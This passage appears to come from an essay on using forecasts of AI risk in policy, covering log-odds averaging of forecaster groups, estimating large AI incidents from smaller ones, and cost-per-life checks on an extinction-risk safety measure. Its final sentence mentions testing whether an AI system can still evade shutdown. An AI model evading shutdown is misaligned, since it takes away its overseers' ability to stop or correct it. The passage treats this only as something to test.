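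To forecast the serious incident, the official should combine models of particular risks, such as cyberattacks, with a crowd's forecast. Averaging the concerned group's 17% and the sceptics' 3% in log-odds gives about 7%, but counting smaller incidents could do more to resolve their disagreement. Suppose AI causes ten incidents a year that each do at least $10 million of damage. If every tenfold increase in damage makes incidents five times rarer, there is a 27% chance of one costing $10 billion or more within four years. If it makes them ten times rarer, the chance is 4%. Officials could estimate how quickly incidents become rarer as damage increases from a few years of good records, as earthquake scientists estimate the frequency of large earthquakes from small ones.

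For extinction, no feature gives a good reason to prefer either group. An average of about 1% would hide the disagreement, so it is more useful to check whether the choice of group changes the decision. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction by 2100. With about 8 billion people alive, it would save an expected 3 million lives on the superforecasters' estimate, at about $3,300 each, and 24 million on the experts' estimate, at about $420 each. Governments routinely spend far more than either amount to prevent a death. Both groups in the tournament also gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing such risks.

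If the superforecasters' 0.38% were a million times too high, as the public's answers in percentages may have been, each life saved would cost over $3 billion and the calculation would fail. It also assumes the measure would cut the risk by a tenth, a causal forecast that nobody can check directly. An official can at least ask for evidence that the measure works on something testable, such as whether an AI system can still evade shutdown.
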